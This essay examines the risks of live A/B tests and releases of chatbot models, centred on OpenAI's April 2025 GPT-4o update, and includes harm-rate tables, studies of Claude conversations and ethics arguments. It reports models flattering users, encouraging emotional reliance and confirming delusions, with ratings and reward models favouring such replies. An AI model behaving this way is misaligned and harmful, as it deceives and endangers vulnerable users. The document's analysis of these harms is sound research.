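OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Complaints came quickly, and late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many of them had used the faulty update.

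The rollback may have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Both descriptions could be true, since the restored version only had to flatter people less than the April update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases do not measure the harm from the April update, which was available for less than a week. Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from enthralled users since March, and some of the crises might have happened without a chatbot.

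#### Why a larger test would not have helped

The A/B test measured whether people liked the update, and they did. Testing it on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A bandit model records a user's loss as a low reward, but with this update some of the harm may have been recorded as a high reward, because a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot gives it good ratings and returns every day.

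The same problem affects other models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In feedback data, users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred such replies.

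*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies probably run these tests mainly to keep users, because it is harder to measure whether a product helped someone. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent, and that it also tracks whether they return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, two months later, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

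### Where releases and experiments overlap

An A/B test is deliberate exploration, while a release gives everyone the version the developer believes is best. OpenAI thought the April update was an improvement, so by this definition releasing it was a mistake rather than an experiment.

In practice, the difference between an A/B test and a release is smaller. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, monitored its use for two days and then changed course. It has also said that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems its evaluations miss. A company that expects to discover faults after a release is partly experimenting on all its users at once, with no comparison group. Rules that applied only to A/B tests could therefore encourage companies to skip the tests and go straight to release.

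### How often users meet harmful outputs

The most detailed figures come from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They had a model check replies in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives the number of harmful replies per 100,000 for four successive models.

| Type of reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
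|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
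| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 also encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 replies per 100,000, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2. It reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 replies per 100,000. Across all eleven categories, at most 312 replies per 100,000 were harmful, or about one in 320.

Users had asked for many of these replies. In the two wrongdoing categories, the model complied with a request, so the likely victims are people other than the user. Someone who asks for a sexual story is also in a different position from a rater who has to read it.

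Progress has been uneven. Six of the nine categories in the table were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5, while both kinds of help with wrongdoing fell by more than half. Some of these changes may not be due to the models, because rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that harm per conversation is falling, but use is growing so fast that total harm is still rising. That estimate is based on OpenAI's published figures for one kind of sensitive conversation, and the newer data suggest that the improvement does not extend to every kind of harm.

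Rare faults still affect many people when a model is widely used. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). If each message got one reply, and 3.7 in 100,000 replies gave unsafe help with self-harm, there would be about 96,000 such replies a day. This estimate is very rough because the rate comes from a later period and covers only the models that reason before they answer.

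Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) posed a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion, and 0.048 per cent showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' judgments more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still often confuse moderate risks with severe ones.

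#### Why averages understate the risk to some users

Harmful replies are more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. About one conversation in 300 involved someone who seemed severely vulnerable.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. A reply that reinforces a delusion will mostly reach people who already have one, so their risk must be far higher than 5.2 in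 100,000.

Tests with simulated users give an idea of how high the rate of harmful replies could be. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had nine invented characters, many of them in high-risk states, talk to the companion app Character.ai. It found that 35.7 per cent of the app's replies were harmful, often because they expressed sympathy with a dangerous belief or plan. The researchers designed these conversations to be risky, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

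### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, each with a different person, and its developer tests a new version on 1 per cent of them. The new version has a fault that appears in one conversation out of 100,000. The test covers a million conversations a day, so the fault reaches about 10 people daily. If the developer released the version to everyone, the fault would reach about 1,000 people a day.

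Suppose that one in twenty of these people reports the fault, and that the developer needs ten reports to recognise a pattern. About 200 people have to encounter the fault before the developer recognises it, whether in a test or after a release. That takes 20 days in the test but less than five hours after a release. The test is safer because fewer people encounter the fault while the developer is withdrawing the version. If withdrawal takes three days, another 30 people encounter it in the test, compared with another 3,000 after a release.

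The test's effect on users also depends on how often the old version has the same fault. If the old version had it twice as often, 20 of the people in the test would have seen it each day without the new version, so the test would spare ten people a day.

### Arguments for and against live tests

Developers can defend live tests by arguing that some faults appear only in real use, because people talk to chatbots for months and in ways that no tester would think of. Delaying an improved model also harms users. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in several kinds of mental health conversation by 65 to 80 per cent, so each further week of testing would have left distressed users with the worse model.

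The April episode is a weak example of a fault that only real use can reveal, because OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong. Developers can also find many faults by replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model judged the new replies, so no user saw them. The rates of 13 kinds of disallowed content changed by at least half. This method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

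Replaying conversations also has weaknesses. It predicted that 10.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, a third of the actual number. Overall, its forecasts of that model's rates were no better than assuming that nothing would change. It generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a person changes over weeks of flattery. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The fault in the invented example would fall below that limit if it affected one reply in a conversation with three or more replies. Live tests are therefore still useful, mainly for rare faults and slow effects, but a short A/B test that tracks ratings is poorly suited to detecting slow effects.

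The main objection to live tests is that the people in them have not agreed to take part and get no pay or aftercare. A random test also reaches people in crisis. If OpenAI tested a version on 1 per cent of 800 million weekly users, its own estimates imply that the test would reach about 5,600 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 12,000 with signs of suicidal planning. It would probably reach minors as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not plan to introduce age verification until December 2025, months after the GPT-4o tests.

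Vulnerable people who are left out of tests still face some risk, because they get the new version at release, before anyone knows how it affects them. Experts can do part of the testing instead. For its October update, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but they knew what they would be reading and were trained to recognise a dangerous reply.

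#### What research ethics would require

The main US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, normally require informed consent. An ethics board can waive it if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. The rules apply mainly to research with federal funding, so a company that tests its own product at its own expense usually does not have to follow them.

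A test of two equally safe writing styles would probably qualify for a waiver, but a test of a version that expert testers already suspect of encouraging dependence probably would not, at least without excluding people at risk or watching closely for harm. Medical trials often have an independent board that can stop the trial if patients are getting worse. An A/B test that tracks only ratings and return visits does not provide the information needed for that decision. Telling users afterwards would be easier, because the developer knows who received which version.

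#### What the public thinks

Many people dislike unannounced experiments. In 2014, news that Facebook had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds caused an outcry, although the measured effect on users' moods was tiny. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often judged a randomised test of two policies to be less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone. That preference is hard to defend when nobody knows which policy is better, because imposing the worse one on everyone harms more people than testing both.

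By contrast, *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. The two findings conflict on whether people object to experiments themselves, and both predate ChatGPT. Neither suggests that the public would accept a test in which one version is dangerous. A developer could respect both views by telling users that it runs tests, letting them opt out in settings, and keeping versions with known safety doubts out of random tests.

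### Users compared with raters

Users greatly outnumber raters, but most users see far fewer harmful outputs than raters do. Someone who reads ten replies a day would see about 11 harmful ones a year at GPT-5.4's rate, including any they asked for. In Anthropic's 2022 study, a typical member of the busiest group of red-teamers may have obtained harmful text in more than 200 conversations.

A small minority of users have much heavier exposure. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Such a conversation may also affect the user differently than it would a rater, who can see that the model is reinforcing someone else's delusion. The user may take each reply as proof. Most users who showed signs of adopting a distorted belief kept believing it, so asking users whether a reply harmed them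 would miss many of the worst cases.

Unlike many raters, users benefit from the improved product, but they have less protection. A rater may have a contract, a warning and a vendor to complain to. A user who becomes ill after an A/B test may never learn that the test took place, and would then have little chance of showing that the experimental version caused the illness.
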